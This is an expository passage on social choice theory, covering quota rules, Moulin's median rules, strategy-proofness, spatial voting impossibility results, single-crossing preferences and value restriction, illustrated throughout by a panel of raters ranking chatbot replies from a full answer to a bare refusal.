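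All of these leans satisfy IIA, because the developer fixes each pair's quota in advance. Weak Pareto holds as long as no quota exceeds the number of raters. A fifth fixed voter at the cautious end would violate it, because the vote would be tied even if all five raters preferred the more helpful reply.

A rule with a lean is not neutral. Three votes out of five are enough to rank a refusal above a full answer, but not to rank a full answer above a refusal. Duggan showed that requiring neutrality would leave only simple majority rule. The developer needs a reason for the lean that doesn't come from the raters' rankings, such as harm to people who are not on the panel. The rule is still anonymous, but any two of the five raters can now keep the more cautious reply on top.

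### Moulin's medians and strategy-proofness

If the chatbot needs only one reply, the panel can use a social choice function. In 1980, Moulin found all the strategy-proof ones that depend only on individuals' favourites. Here strategy-proofness need only rule out gains from misreporting by individuals, not by coalitions. Weymark proves the following version for any set of two or more options on a line, so it covers the five replies as well as a continuous scale:

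> A social choice function on single-peaked rankings is strategy-proof, anonymous and Pareto efficient if and only if it always chooses the median of the n individual favourites and n − 1 fixed values.

Pareto efficiency means the rule never chooses an option if everyone prefers another. Moulin assumed that the choice depends only on people's favourite options, but Weymark shows that strategy-proofness and efficiency already imply this.

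Medians are strategy-proof because a rater can't bring the median closer to their favourite by misreporting it. If a rater's favourite lies to the right of the median, reporting a point even further right leaves the median where it is. Reporting a point further left either changes nothing or moves the median left, away from the rater's favourite. Averages are not strategy-proof. If three raters want caution levels 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5, but the rater who wants 4 can make it exactly 4 by reporting 1.

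We can see why no other rules qualify by fixing the reports of all raters but one. The remaining rater can reach certain replies by changing their own report, and the rule must give that rater the best of these, or they could gain by lying. Weymark shows that the reachable replies form an unbroken stretch of the scale, so the best one is the one nearest the rater's favourite. In the example with a quota of four, D can reach replies 2 to 5 and gets reply 4.

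Weymark's proof adds raters one at a time and derives Moulin's formula with one parameter for each coalition. Under anonymity, the parameter depends only on the coalition's size. For a coalition of k raters, the parameter is the reply the rule chooses when k raters report the helpful end as their favourite and the others report the cautious end. With a quota of four, the parameter is reply 5 when k is 1, 2 or 3, and reply 1 when k is 4. These four values are the favourites of the four fixed voters.

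Moulin noted that coalitions cannot manipulate these rules either.

If we drop efficiency but still require the replies the rule can choose to form an unbroken stretch, the rule has n + 1 fixed values instead of n − 1. The two extra values allow limits that even a unanimous panel cannot overrule. For five raters, the fixed values 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5 select the median favourite unless it is the full answer. If all five raters put the full answer first, the rule still chooses the answer with warnings. This result is inefficient, although no rater can gain by lying.

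### Why rankings and choices match only partly

The reply that a quota rule ranks first is the median of the raters' favourites and the fixed voters' favourites. Each quota rule therefore yields one of Moulin's efficient choice rules. On the reply scale, each of those choice rules also comes from some quota rule, since we can give the fixed voters any single-peaked rankings with the favourites that the choice rule requires.

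However, many quota rules lead to the same choice. Lederer, in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, notes that Moulin's rules can also be written with thresholds, and this form shows why. The rule chooses the leftmost reply for which the number of raters with their favourite there or further left meets the quota for that reply against its right-hand neighbour. If no reply before the last one meets its quota, the rule chooses the last. In the example, one rater has a favourite at or before reply 1, three at or before reply 2, three at or before reply 3 and four at or before reply 4. With a quota of four, the rule chooses reply 4.

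The choice therefore depends on only four of the ten quotas, those for neighbouring replies. With two raters, there are 16 quota rules but only five efficient median choice rules. With five raters, there are 2,772 quota rules and 70 efficient median choice rules.

The other six quotas matter if the chosen reply becomes unavailable. With a quota of four and the rankings above, the partial answer replaces the explained refusal, because four raters prefer reply 3 to reply 5. If D's ranking were 4-5-3-2-1, only three would, and the bare refusal would replace the explained refusal. D's favourite is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the raters' favourites alone which reply is second best. The favourites are enough only if the remaining replies form an unbroken stretch, in which case the one nearest to the median wins.

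Some choice rules have no counterpart among Arrovian rankings. The rule that never chooses a full answer is an example, because weak Pareto requires the group to rank reply 1 above reply 2 when every rater does. Conversely, some Arrovian rules on a continuous scale can leave the group without a best level, and these have no counterpart among choice rules.

### Misreporting when the result is a ranking

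Strategy-proofness is harder to define when the result is a ranking of all the replies. A rater whose ranking is 1-2-3-4-5 would presumably prefer the collective ranking 2-1-3-4-5 to 2-3-1-4-5, which disagrees with the rater on one more pair. But we cannot infer from the rater's ranking whether 2-3-4-1-5 is better or worse than 3-2-1-4-5, because each disagrees with the rater on a pair where the other agrees.

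Bossert and Sprumont (2014), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, avoid such comparisons. They call a rule strategy-proof if misreporting never produces a different collective ranking that lies between the original one and the rater's own, with "between" defined as for median graphs. According to Athanasoglou (2016), they regard this as the weakest meaningful definition.

Under a quota rule on strict single-peaked rankings, a rater cannot lie to obtain a collective ranking that lies between the honest result and the rater's own ranking. Such a ranking would have to change the order of at least one pair in the rater's favour, which a lie cannot do. If the collective ranking puts y above x but the rater prefers x, the rater's honest ballot already counts for x, so lying cannot add a vote for x and may take one away. A lie can therefore change the collective order of a pair only against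 the rater's preference.

This argument also covers a stricter definition. Athanasoglou (2025) compares rankings by their Kemeny distance, the number of pairs they order differently. Under a quota rule, every pair that a lie changes moves the collective ranking further from the liar's true ranking, so lying never brings the two closer.

The Borda count fails even the weak definition on single-peaked rankings. Suppose two raters rank the first four replies 1-2-3-4 and a third ranks them 2-1-3-4. Reply 1 gets eight points, reply 2 seven, reply 3 three and reply 4 none, so the collective ranking is 1-2-3-4. If the third rater instead reports 2-3-4-1, the scores become six, seven, four and one, and the collective ranking changes to 2-1-3-4, which is the third rater's true ranking. Majority rule returns 1-2-3-4 in both cases.

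Bossert and Sprumont study three classes of strategy-proof rules without assuming single-peaked rankings: rules that alter the majority relation in a monotonic way, rules that improve on a fixed status quo, and generalisations of the Condorcet–Kemeny method, which selects the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. Arrow's theorem applies when all rankings are possible, so any of these rules that satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator must violate IIA.

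Athanasoglou contrasts their approach with Sato's, which also required *bounded response*, meaning that if one person changes the order of a single pair, at most one pair may change in the collective ranking. Athanasoglou finds little justification for this requirement and notes that many compelling rules violate it. Quota rules satisfy it because, under IIA, a change in how someone ranks one pair cannot affect the collective ranking of any other pair.

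### Distance and indifference

More choice rules are strategy-proof if raters rank levels purely by distance from a favourite, because fewer lies can then benefit them. Massó and Moreno de Barreda describe all the rules that are strategy-proof in this case.

Suppose the software offers only caution levels 2 and 8, and three raters want levels 1, 4 and 9. A rule could take the median, 4, and move it to the nearer available level, 2. The rater who wants 4 has no reason to object if only distance matters. But a single-peaked ranking with its peak at 4 may put 8 above 2, and a rater with that ranking could report 6 and get level 8.

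Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that every strategy-proof rule for symmetric preferences is one of Moulin's rules, possibly with jumps of this kind. Each jump must occur at the midpoint of a gap, and no fixed value may lie inside a gap. If the median falls exactly on the midpoint, the rule may choose either end of the gap, as long as moving favourites to the right never moves the choice to the left. For three raters and the ordinary median, there are six anonymous ways to make this choice at each gap.

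Efficiency rules out the jumps if every level on the scale is available, because the rule must choose a level inside the gap when all raters want it. For anonymous and efficient rules, symmetry therefore adds no rules to Moulin's list. If some levels are unavailable, a strategy-proof rule must have gaps in its range. The developer could avoid relying on symmetry by asking raters for their favourite among the available levels. Weymark's version of the theorem applies directly to those levels if no rater has two favourites among them.

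Allowing more preferences leaves fewer rules. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, also let people be indifferent among all levels. They require that every level be chosen in some profile, that no person can gain by misreporting alone, and that no two people can misreport together so that at least one gains and neither loses. With three or more people, only *target rules with a default* meet these requirements. Such a rule chooses a fixed target level unless all the favourites lie on the same side of it, in which case the rule chooses the favourite nearest to the target. If everyone is indifferent, it chooses the default level. When nobody is indifferent, the rule gives the same result as taking the median with all n − 1 fixed voters' favourites at the target.

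The ordinary median fails because an indifferent person can lie to help someone else without being worse off. Suppose A wants level 1, B wants level 9 and C is indifferent. C can make the median 1 or 9 by claiming to want that level. Whatever the rule chooses when C is honest, A or B would prefer C to lie. With a target of 5, the result is 5 whatever C claims.

This standard is demanding, since C gains nothing by helping. If we rule out only lies that benefit every participant, the median still qualifies. The rule could, for instance, treat an indifferent rater as if their favourite were a level fixed in advance.

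## Two qualities instead of one scale

A rater may judge replies by two separate qualities, helpfulness and caution, instead of placing them on one scale. A reply then has two scores, and it can do badly on both. When people speak of a trade-off between two qualities, they may mean any of three situations:

- The replies lie on a frontier, where more helpfulness always costs some caution. Rankings along the frontier are single-peaked if it has the right shape.
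- The options fill a whole region, and each rater prefers whatever is nearest to an ideal combination. Arrow's impossibility then returns.
- Raters agree on every reply's scores and differ only in how much weight they give each quality. Majority rule then works even when the rankings are not single-peaked.

### Replies on a frontier

A reply is on the *frontier* if no feasible reply is better in one quality and at least as good in the other. Moving along the frontier from the most helpful reply to the most cautious gives an axis. Rankings on this axis are single-peaked under three assumptions:

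- The feasible set is *convex*, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
- Preferences are convex, which means that any point on the line between two options is at least as good as the worse of the two.
- Preferences are increasing, which means that more of one quality is better if there is no less of the other.

Let x, y and z be three points on the frontier, with x the most helpful, z the most cautious and y between them. Let m be the point on the straight line from x to z that is as helpful as y. Since the feasible set is convex, m is feasible. It cannot be more cautious than y, because then y would not be on the frontier. Every rater therefore likes y at least as much as m, because preferences are increasing, and likes m at least as much as the worse of x and z, because preferences are convex. So no rater can rank y strictly below both x and z.

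Ruling out ties requires one more assumption. If the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), a rater who adds up the two scores is indifferent among all its points. Such ties disappear if the frontier bulges outwards, so that y is strictly better than m, or if raters strictly prefer m to the worse of x and z. Either condition makes the rankings strictly quasi-concave. On a continuous frontier, such a ranking is single-peaked if it has a best point. A best point exists if the feasible set is bounded and includes its edges, and the rater's preferences have no jumps.

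Glazer and Grofman (1988) give a version of this argument for government policies in *Limitations of the spatial model*, but they doubt that real frontiers usually have the right shape. In their example, an economy divides its labour between highways and apples. Highway output equals L, the share of labour that goes into highways. Apple output is √((1 − L)/2) if L is below one half and √(L(1 − L)) if L is above one half, because a large enough highway network makes apple growing more productive. The frontier therefore has a dent at L = 1/2.

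Suppose someone values a unit of highways at 40% as much as a unit of apples. This person's total is about 0.71 when highways take 22% of the labour, 0.70 at 50% and 0.74 at 69%. The total has two peaks with a lower point between them, even though the person's preferences are ordinary. Glazer and Grofman expect such dips wherever public goods or side effects matter, as with pollution, defence and roads.

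The same thing can happen with three replies:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Caution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full answer) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 (partial answer) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 (bare refusal) | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A partial answer could earn these scores by leaving out what the user needs while still including some dangerous detail. All three replies are on the frontier, since none is at least as good as another in both qualities. But a rater who gives the two qualities equal weight ranks the partial answer last. The proof fails because no available reply scores (5, 5), halfway between the two extremes.

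Suppose a rater gives helpfulness a weight w between 0 and 1 and caution a weight of 1 − w. The three replies are then worth 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w), so the partial answer comes last for every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. If it scored 6 on both qualities instead, it would never come last, because 10w and 10(1 − w) add up to 10 and cannot both exceed 6. Whether a trade-off produces single-peaked rankings therefore depends on how good the compromises are, and not only on whether more of one quality means less of the other.

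With three qualities, the frontier is usually a surface, and its points have no natural left-to-right order. Glazer and Grofman note that convexity still gives each person a best point on this surface, and that points become less attractive farther from it.

### Options that fill a region

Suppose raters set two levels between 0 and 10, one for how much detail a reply should contain and one for how many warnings. Too much of either is as bad as too little, so each rater has an *ideal point* and ranks all other points by their distance from it. On a line, raters with such preferences can use every rule in the earlier sections. Ehlers and Storcken prove that in two or more dimensions, only dictatorships remain:

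Suppose the options form a set in a space of two or more dimensions. The set's interior is non-empty and connected, and every option lies in the interior or on its boundary. Each individual ranks the options by distance from an ideal point, which may be any point in the set. Then no social welfare function satisfies weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship.

A point is in the interior if it has options on all sides. The square of detail and warning levels meets the conditions, and so does any other bounded convex region that isn't flat.

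Border (1984), in *An impossibility theorem for spatial models*, had already proved the result for options that fill the entire space. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Social choice with analytic preferences*, proved it for the set of all points without negative coordinates. Both proofs rely on the set of options being unbounded. Ehlers and Storcken wanted a theorem for bounded sets because budgets limit the options governments have.

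Three options are enough to show the problem. Option x has detail 2 and warnings 2, y has detail 8 and warnings 2, and z has detail 5 and warnings 8.

| Rater | Ideal point | Squared distance to x | To y | To z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | 17 | 26 | x-y-z |
| B | (7, 5) | 34 | 10 | 13 | y-z-x |
| C | (4, 6) | 20 | 32 | 5 | z-x-y |

This is a Condorcet cycle, and majority rule does even worse if the raters may vote on every point in the square. Suppose they start at (6, 6). A and C vote to move to (3, 5), then A and B vote to move to (5, 2), and then B and C vote to move to (7, 8). All three raters like this last point less than (6, 6). In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that if every point can be beaten by another, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice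 and Voting*, counts this among the foundational results on spatial voting.

Rules other than majority rule fail too. The point (5, 4.25) is equally far from x, y and z. Raters with ideal points at or near it can rank the three options in any of the six strict orders, or with any possible tie. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to x, y and z, and one rater dictates their order. The same is true of any triangle whose angles are all smaller than 90°, because the point equally far from its corners lies inside it.

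### How power gets around a point

On a line, a coalition's power to put a above options to the right of a never carries over to options on the left, but in the plane it can. For example, four options b, c, d and e can lie at the same distance from a, each 60° further around it than the last, so that e is directly opposite b. Then a, b and c form an equilateral triangle, so raters can rank them in any order. The spreading step in Arrow's proof therefore works, and a coalition that is decisive for a over b is also decisive for a over c. Repeating the step with the triangle a, c, d and then a, d, e extends its power to a over d and a over e.

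The rest of the proof shows that every triangle has the same dictator. Two triangles that share a pair of options must have the same dictator, since two people cannot both dictate the order of that pair. Le Breton and Weymark call this method the *local approach*, because it finds dictators on small sets and then links the sets. Ehlers and Storcken link small discs along a path through the interior of the region, then extend the dictator's power to its edge.

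They also show that both conditions on the region matter. Suppose the options form two squares with sides of length 1, one directly above the other, with a gap of 8 between them. Rater A decides the order within the lower square and every comparison between the squares, while rater B decides the order within the upper square. The result is a ranking because A always prefers every point in one square to every point in the other. Each rater is a dictator within one square, but neither is a dictator over the whole region.

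If even a line of options connects the two squares, A and B must be the same person. A can get lower points ranked above higher ones in the bottom square, and by the one-dimensional lemma A can also do this along the line and in the top square. Only B can do this in the top square, because B is the dictator there.

The other condition excludes "tails", thin lines of options that stick out of the region. Suppose a tail extends from a square and there are two raters, A and B. A decides every comparison except those between two points on the tail, where the point nearer the square ranks higher if either rater prefers it. Ehlers and Storcken prove that this rule always produces a ranking. A is not a dictator, because B can overrule A on the tail. The tail is one-dimensional, so it allows some of the freedom in choosing a rule that a line does.

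Measuring distance in other ways doesn't avoid the impossibility. *Oligarchies in Spatial Environments* (Ehlers and Storcken, 2007) covers a family of measures that includes adding the difference in detail to the difference in warnings. It also shows that if only strict collective preference has to be transitive, the rule must have a group of oligarchs. On a line, this weaker requirement made majority rule acceptable for any number of raters. In the published version (Ehlers and Storcken, 2009), the impossibility again requires a connected interior and no tails.

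A group has better prospects if it needs only one acceptable option instead of a full ranking. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no other option can win a 64% majority against the average voter's favourite. Three raters are too few for this to help, because if their ideal points don't lie on one line, then for every point there is another that two of the three prefer, and two thirds is more than 64%.

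The assumption of ideal points can be wrong. In Glazer and Grofman's example, a parent may want a school built half a mile from home, because a school next door is noisy. The best sites then form a circle around the house, and all of them are better than the site of the house itself. A spatial model with enough dimensions can still fit such preferences. Glazer and Grofman cite a result by the psychologist Clyde Coombs that m − 1 dimensions are enough for any rankings of m options, but they object that these dimensions may have nothing to do with the issue as voters see it. A good four-dimensional fit to rankings of five replies would therefore be no evidence that raters think in terms of ideal points.

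### Ranking each quality separately

Raters could also submit one ranking for helpfulness and another for caution. The political theorist David Miller argued in 1992 that preferences often fail to be single-peaked because they mix several issues, and that groups should separate the issues first. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List asks what happens if this separation fully succeeds and the rankings for each quality are single-peaked.

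According to List, one quality must be *dominant*, meaning that whenever all raters prefer x to y in that quality, the collective ranking puts x above y, whatever they think about the other qualities. This is true of every rule that combines the separate rankings into one collective ranking and satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. Weak Pareto requires the collective ranking to put x above y only if all raters prefer x to y in every quality. IIA allows the collective order of x and y to depend only on how raters rank the two in each quality.

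The proof starts with profiles in which all raters agree on the helpfulness ranking and all agree on the caution ranking. Identical rankings are always single-peaked on some axis, so each of these two rankings can be any ranking. The two qualities can therefore be treated as two individuals with unrestricted rankings, and Arrow's theorem implies that one of them is a dictator. List then extends the result to profiles in which raters disagree.

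The group can avoid having a dictator by taking a majority vote on helpfulness and using caution only to break ties. But if the number of raters is odd and their rankings are strict, there are no ties and caution never affects the result. List accepts such a hierarchy when people agree on which quality matters more. However, he cites election research suggesting that parties often compete more over which issues deserve priority than over the best policy on each issue.

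The theorem depends on List's definition of single-peakedness, which lets the axis for each quality change from one profile to the next. Any ranking on a quality is therefore allowed if everyone shares it. If all the rankings for both qualities had to be single-peaked on the same fixed axis, the group could count each ranking as a separate ballot and apply majority rule, with a fixed voter to break ties. List doubts that a shared axis is realistic, since the qualities were separated because they order the options differently.

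If the group can decide on each quality separately, it doesn't need to combine them. The three raters in the example could choose the median level of detail, 4, and the median level of warnings, 5. But A and B would both prefer (5, 4) to (4, 5), so a point chosen by separate medians can lose a majority vote.

### Raters who differ only in their weights

Now suppose the raters agree on the scores of every reply and disagree only about the weight w of helpfulness. With the scores (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the weight determines the ranking:

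| Weight on helpfulness | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 5-3-1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 5-1-3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1-5-3 |
| Above 0.6 | 1-3-5 |

Each pair of replies changes places exactly once as the weight increases: replies 1 and 3 at 0.4, replies 1 and 5 at 0.5, and replies 3 and 5 at 0.6. No two replies can change places more than once, whatever their scores, because the difference in their values is w times their difference in helpfulness plus (1 − w) times their difference in caution. Plotted against w, this difference is a straight line, so it crosses zero at most once unless the two replies have identical scores.

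Rankings are *single-crossing* if the individuals can be lined up so that, for every pair of options, preference switches at most once along the line. Here the raters are ordered by their weights. *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (Saporiti, 2009) explains that the condition also arises without weighted sums, whenever people differ in one number that steadily raises or lowers the rate at which they trade one good for another. In models of income tax, this number is often a person's income. If someone prefers the higher of two tax rates, so does everyone poorer, because they gain more from redistribution.

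For an odd number of raters with strict single-crossing rankings, the majority ranking is the ranking of the median rater in the line. Suppose this rater prefers x to y. Since the preference between x and y switches at most once along the line, everyone on at least one side of the median rater also prefers x to y, and together with the median rater they form a majority. This holds for every pair, so the two rankings are the same.

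Suppose five raters have the weights 0.2, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9. The median weight is 0.55, which gives the ranking 1-5-3. Majority rule gives the same ranking, because four raters prefer reply 1 to reply 3, three prefer 1 to 5 and three prefer 5 to 3. Reply 3, the partial answer, comes last because it loses to both other replies, although only two of the five raters put it last.

Saporiti traces this result to work by Kevin Roberts in 1977 and Jean-Michel Grandmont in 1978. Rothstein (1991), in *Representative Voter Theorems*, calls the person in the middle the *representative voter*. With an even number of voters, if the representative voter strictly prefers one option to another, the preferred option wins or ties. The representative voter is not a dictator, because someone else is in the middle if the weights change.

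Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015) point out in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* that single-peaked rankings don't guarantee a representative voter. In an earlier example, raters with the rankings 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1 and 3-2-1-4 produced the majority ranking 2-3-1-4, which none of them held. Their rankings were single-peaked on the same order of the replies, but no order of the raters made the rankings single-crossing.

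Neither condition implies the other. The rankings 1-3-5, 1-5-3 and 5-3-1 all appear in the table of weights, so they are single-crossing. But each of the three replies comes last in one of them, so no axis makes them single-peaked. Conversely, Saporiti gives an example that is single-peaked but not single-crossing, which in the numbers of the reply scale has the rankings 2-3-4-1, 4-3-2-1 and 3-2-1-4. If these were single-crossing, the three raters could be lined up so that the middle one agreed with at least one of the others on every pair. But only the first rater prefers 2 to 3, only the second prefers 4 to 2, and only the third prefers 1 to 4, so none of them can be in the middle.

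For a fixed order of m options, a single-crossing set contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 strict rankings, because each pair of options can switch order only once. For five replies the maximum is 11, compared with 16 single-peaked rankings, and for ten replies it is 46, compared with 512. So although single-crossing allows someone to rank the middle reply last, it allows fewer rankings overall.

### Rules based on a median weight

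Other rules besides majority rule also work in this situation. Bossert and Weymark (1993), in *An Alternative Characterization of Paretian Generalized Median Social Welfare Functions*, consider options whose scores on the two qualities can be any non-negative numbers, and individuals who rank them by a weighted sum with positive weights on both. They add n − 1 fixed voters to the n individuals, and these fixed voters may put all their weight on one quality. The group then ranks all options by the weighted sum that uses the median of the 2n − 1 weights.

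These are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, weak Pareto and IIA if the collective ranking must also come from a weighted sum with two positive weights. Bossert and Weymark also replace the weighted-sum requirement with continuity of the collective ranking and a form of neutrality that compares different pairs of options within a single profile.

Fixed voters can make the result lean to one side, as they did on the reply scale. Suppose three fixed voters care only about caution and one cares only about helpfulness. With the five raters above, the nine weights are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The median falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the ranking changes from 1-5-3 to 5-1-3.

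An even number of raters has two middle weights, and averaging them would violate IIA. If two raters have the weights 0.2 and 0.7, the average is 0.45, and the refusal ranks above the full answer. If the second rater's weight rises to 0.9, the average becomes 0.55, and the full answer ranks above the refusal, even though neither rater has changed how they rank those two replies. In their survey, Le Breton and Weymark avoid this by always choosing the middle weight that gives the smaller slope to the line through points a rater likes equally.

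If there are only a few replies, a developer could instead set a quota for each pair. With the scores in the table, everyone who prefers reply 3 to reply 5 also prefers 1 to 5, and everyone who prefers 1 to 5 also prefers 1 to 3. To be safe, the quota for 1 over 3 must therefore be no higher than the quota for 1 over 5, which must be no higher than the quota for 3 over 5. This is the reverse of the order for single-peaked rankings.

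The previous section's rule leaned against the full answer alone. It set a quota of four for pairs that include the full answer and three for all others, and it was safe for single-peaked rankings. Now suppose five raters have the weights 0.2, 0.45, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and reply 1 is the full answer. Four prefer reply 1 to reply 3, so 1 ranks above 3. Three prefer 3 to 5, so 3 ranks above 5. Only three prefer 1 to 5, and 1 needs four, so 5 ranks above 1 and the result is a cycle. A quota that is the same for every pair is safe in both situations.

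The rules for choosing a single reply also change. Saporiti considers the largest possible single-crossing sets of rankings and finds the rules that are anonymous and strategy-proof and that choose an option whenever everyone ranks it first. As in Moulin's theorem, these rules take the median of the n favourites and n − 1 fixed values, but the fixed values must be options that somebody could rank first. With the scores above, nobody ranks the partial answer first, so it cannot be a fixed value.

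For example, two raters might use the partial answer as their fixed value. One scores the replies, from least to most complete, 1-3-5, and the other scores them 5-1-3. The median of their two favourites and the fixed value is the partial answer, which is the second rater's last choice. The second rater can get the full answer instead by claiming to favour it.

### When weights are not the only difference

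The median-weight result requires raters to agree on the scores, and a single disagreement about how good the partial answer is can be enough to break it. Suppose rater B gives the partial answer 6 on both qualities, while A and C give it 4. A and B both have a weight of 0.45, and C has a weight of 0.7. A then ranks the answers 5-1-3, B ranks them 3-5-1 and C ranks them 1-3-5, which is a Condorcet cycle.

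It also needs exactly two qualities. Suppose raters judge replies by helpfulness, caution and brevity, and three replies have the scores (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). If three raters each care almost entirely about a different quality, their preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though they agree on every score. Le Breton and Weymark report that Kalai, Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result in 1979: every Arrovian rule is a dictatorship if options can have any non-negative scores on three or more qualities and individuals may choose any positive weights.

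## Raters who rank the middle last

Raters who agree on both scores of every reply can rank the partial answer last without causing a cycle, because their rankings are single-crossing. Most panels have no such guarantee. If most raters have single-peaked rankings and a few *deviate* (their rankings don't fit the axis), majority rule may still give a ranking, depending on how the rest of the panel divides.

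### One rater can complete a cycle

Suppose rater A ranks the first three replies 1-2-3 and rater B ranks them 2-3-1. Both rankings are single-peaked. Rater C thinks a chatbot should either leave out the dangerous details or give them plainly, so C likes a full answer with a lecture least and ranks the replies 3-1-2. A and C prefer 1 to 2, A and B prefer 2 to 3, and B and C prefer 3 to 1, which is a Condorcet cycle. A rater who would refuse or answer, but never hedge, can have the same effect on replies 1, 3 and 5.

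C can complete a cycle in any panel with an odd number of raters, provided there are at least three. Elkind and colleagues use a profile in which equal numbers of people hold A's and B's rankings and one person holds C's. With 101 raters, 50 rank the replies 1-2-3, 50 rank them 2-3-1 and one ranks them 3-1-2. Reply 1 then beats reply 2 by 51 to 50, reply 2 beats reply 3 by 100 to 1, and reply 3 beats reply 1 by 51 to 50.

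C can create a cycle only if the other 100 raters happen to tie on exactly two of the three pairs. Those raters are single-peaked, so their strict majorities never form a cycle, and C can change the result only where they tie. If one of them switched from 2-3-1 to 1-2-3, both ties would disappear and the panel would rank the replies 1-2-3, however C ranked them.

### Why no ranking can be added safely

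By the theorem of Ehlers and Storcken on the limits of majority rule, an odd panel of three or more that may hold any single-peaked ranking cannot safely add even one ranking that is not strictly quasi-concave. Such a ranking puts the middle one of some three options last or tied for last. Let a, b and c be these options, from left to right. The earlier proof used calibration relations, but we can also write down the troublesome profiles directly. Two single-peaked raters are enough to cause trouble in each case:

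| The added ranking | The two single-peaked rankings | Majority result |
|---|---|---|
| c-a-b | a-b-c and b-c-a | a above b, b above c, c above a |
| a-c-b | c-b-a and b-a-c | a above c, c above b, b above a |
| a and c tied, both above b | a-b-c and b-c-a | a above b, b above c, but a tied with c |
| a above b and c, which are tied | c-b-a and b-a-c | b above a, a above c, but b tied with c |
| all three tied | a-b-c and b-c-a | b above c, but a tied with both |

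If c ranks above a tie between a and b, the mirror image of the fourth row applies. For larger panels, we can add pairs of raters, one ranking a-b-c and the other c-b-a, since their votes cancel out.

For strict rankings of finitely many replies, strictly quasi-concave and single-peaked mean the same thing. Of the 120 strict rankings of five replies, 16 are single-peaked, and allowing any of the other 104 alongside them makes a majority cycle possible.

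Larger safe sets exist, but they leave out some single-peaked rankings. With five options, the largest set on which majority rule never produces a cycle has 20 rankings. Puppe considers cycle-free sets that contain two exactly opposite rankings and in which any ranking can be turned into any other by swapping neighbouring options, without leaving the set. He shows that if every option comes first in at least one ranking in such a set, all its rankings are single-peaked on one axis. Some sets with 20 rankings meet the conditions on opposites and swaps but are too large to be single-peaked on one axis, so each has at least one option that nobody may rank first.

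The theorem concerns majority rule, and other rules can still meet Arrow's conditions when a ranking is added. Suppose two raters may each hold any of the four single-peaked rankings of replies 1, 2 and 3, or C's ranking, 3-1-2. The group adopts the first rater's ranking, except that reply 2 goes above reply 1 if either rater prefers it. This always gives a ranking, because anyone who prefers 1 to 2 holds 1-2-3 or 3-1-2, and in both the two replies are adjacent and can be swapped. The first rater is not a dictator, because the second can put reply 2 above reply 1 even when the first disagrees. If raters may also hold 1-3-2, all six strict rankings are possible, and by Arrow's theorem only dictatorships meet his conditions.

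### Value restriction

If every rater on a panel ranks the middle reply last, the only possible rankings are 1-3-2 and 3-1-2, and majority rule adopts whichever is more common. The cycle came from mixing these raters with single-peaked ones. The economist Amartya Sen found a general condition in 1966. A profile is *value-restricted* if, for every three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second or nobody ranks last among the three.

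With an odd number of strict rankings, value restriction guarantees a transitive majority ranking. Suppose there were a cycle, with majorities preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Any two majorities share a member, so somebody prefers a to b and b to c, and therefore ranks them a-b-c. Likewise, somebody ranks them b-c-a and somebody else c-a-b. Each option then comes first for one of these people, second for another and last for the third, so the profile is not value-restricted.

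Single-peaked rankings satisfy the condition because nobody ranks the middle option last. Two other kinds of rankings satisfy it in different ways.

A ranking is *single-dipped* if it has one least favourite option, the dip, and options improve with distance from the dip on either side. No rater with such a ranking puts the middle one of any three options first. Reversing a single-dipped ranking gives a single-peaked one, so every Arrovian rule from the earlier sections has a counterpart here, which reverses each rater's ranking, applies the original rule and reverses the result. The winner on the reply scale is always the full answer or the bare refusal.

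Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of two or more options can be split into two groups so that each person ranks one whole group above the other. The economist Ken-Ichi Inada introduced the idea in 1964. In *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026) describe these rankings with a tree whose leaves are the options. Each person's ranking comes from reversing the order of the branches at any number of forks, then reading the leaves from left to right.

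Raters might, for example, first decide whether the chatbot should answer at all, which separates replies 1, 2 and 3 from 4 and 5. Among the answers, they decide whether a complete one is better than a partial one, and then whether a complete answer should carry warnings. Among the refusals, they decide whether the chatbot should explain itself. These four choices give 16 rankings, as many as there are single-peaked ones. One of them is 5-4-2-1-3, held by someone who prefers a refusal but thinks any answer should be complete.

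Among any three options, the first fork that divides them separates one from the other two, so nobody ranks that one second. An odd-sized panel can therefore vote on one fork at a time. If a majority prefers the refusals as a group, both refusals beat all three answers, and the panel then only has to order the replies within each group. But this works only if everyone's ranking fits the same tree. In the opening cycle, A and C fit the tree described here, but B does not, because B puts the partial answer between the two complete ones.

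Value restriction is sufficient for a transitive result but not necessary. If one rater ranks the replies 1-2-3, one ranks them 2-3-1 and three rank them 3-1-2, the profile contains the rankings of a Condorcet cycle. Majority rule still produces the ranking 3-1-2, because three of the five raters hold it.

### A safety margin

Suppose k of n raters deviate, and the remaining n − k have strict single-peaked rankings. For a pair x and y, let p of the single-peaked raters prefer x and q prefer y. If p − q is greater than k, x wins even if all k deviating raters prefer y, because q + k is still less than p. If the single-peaked raters' winning margin is greater than k on every pair, the panel's ranking is the one they would have chosen alone, so it is transitive and single-peaked.

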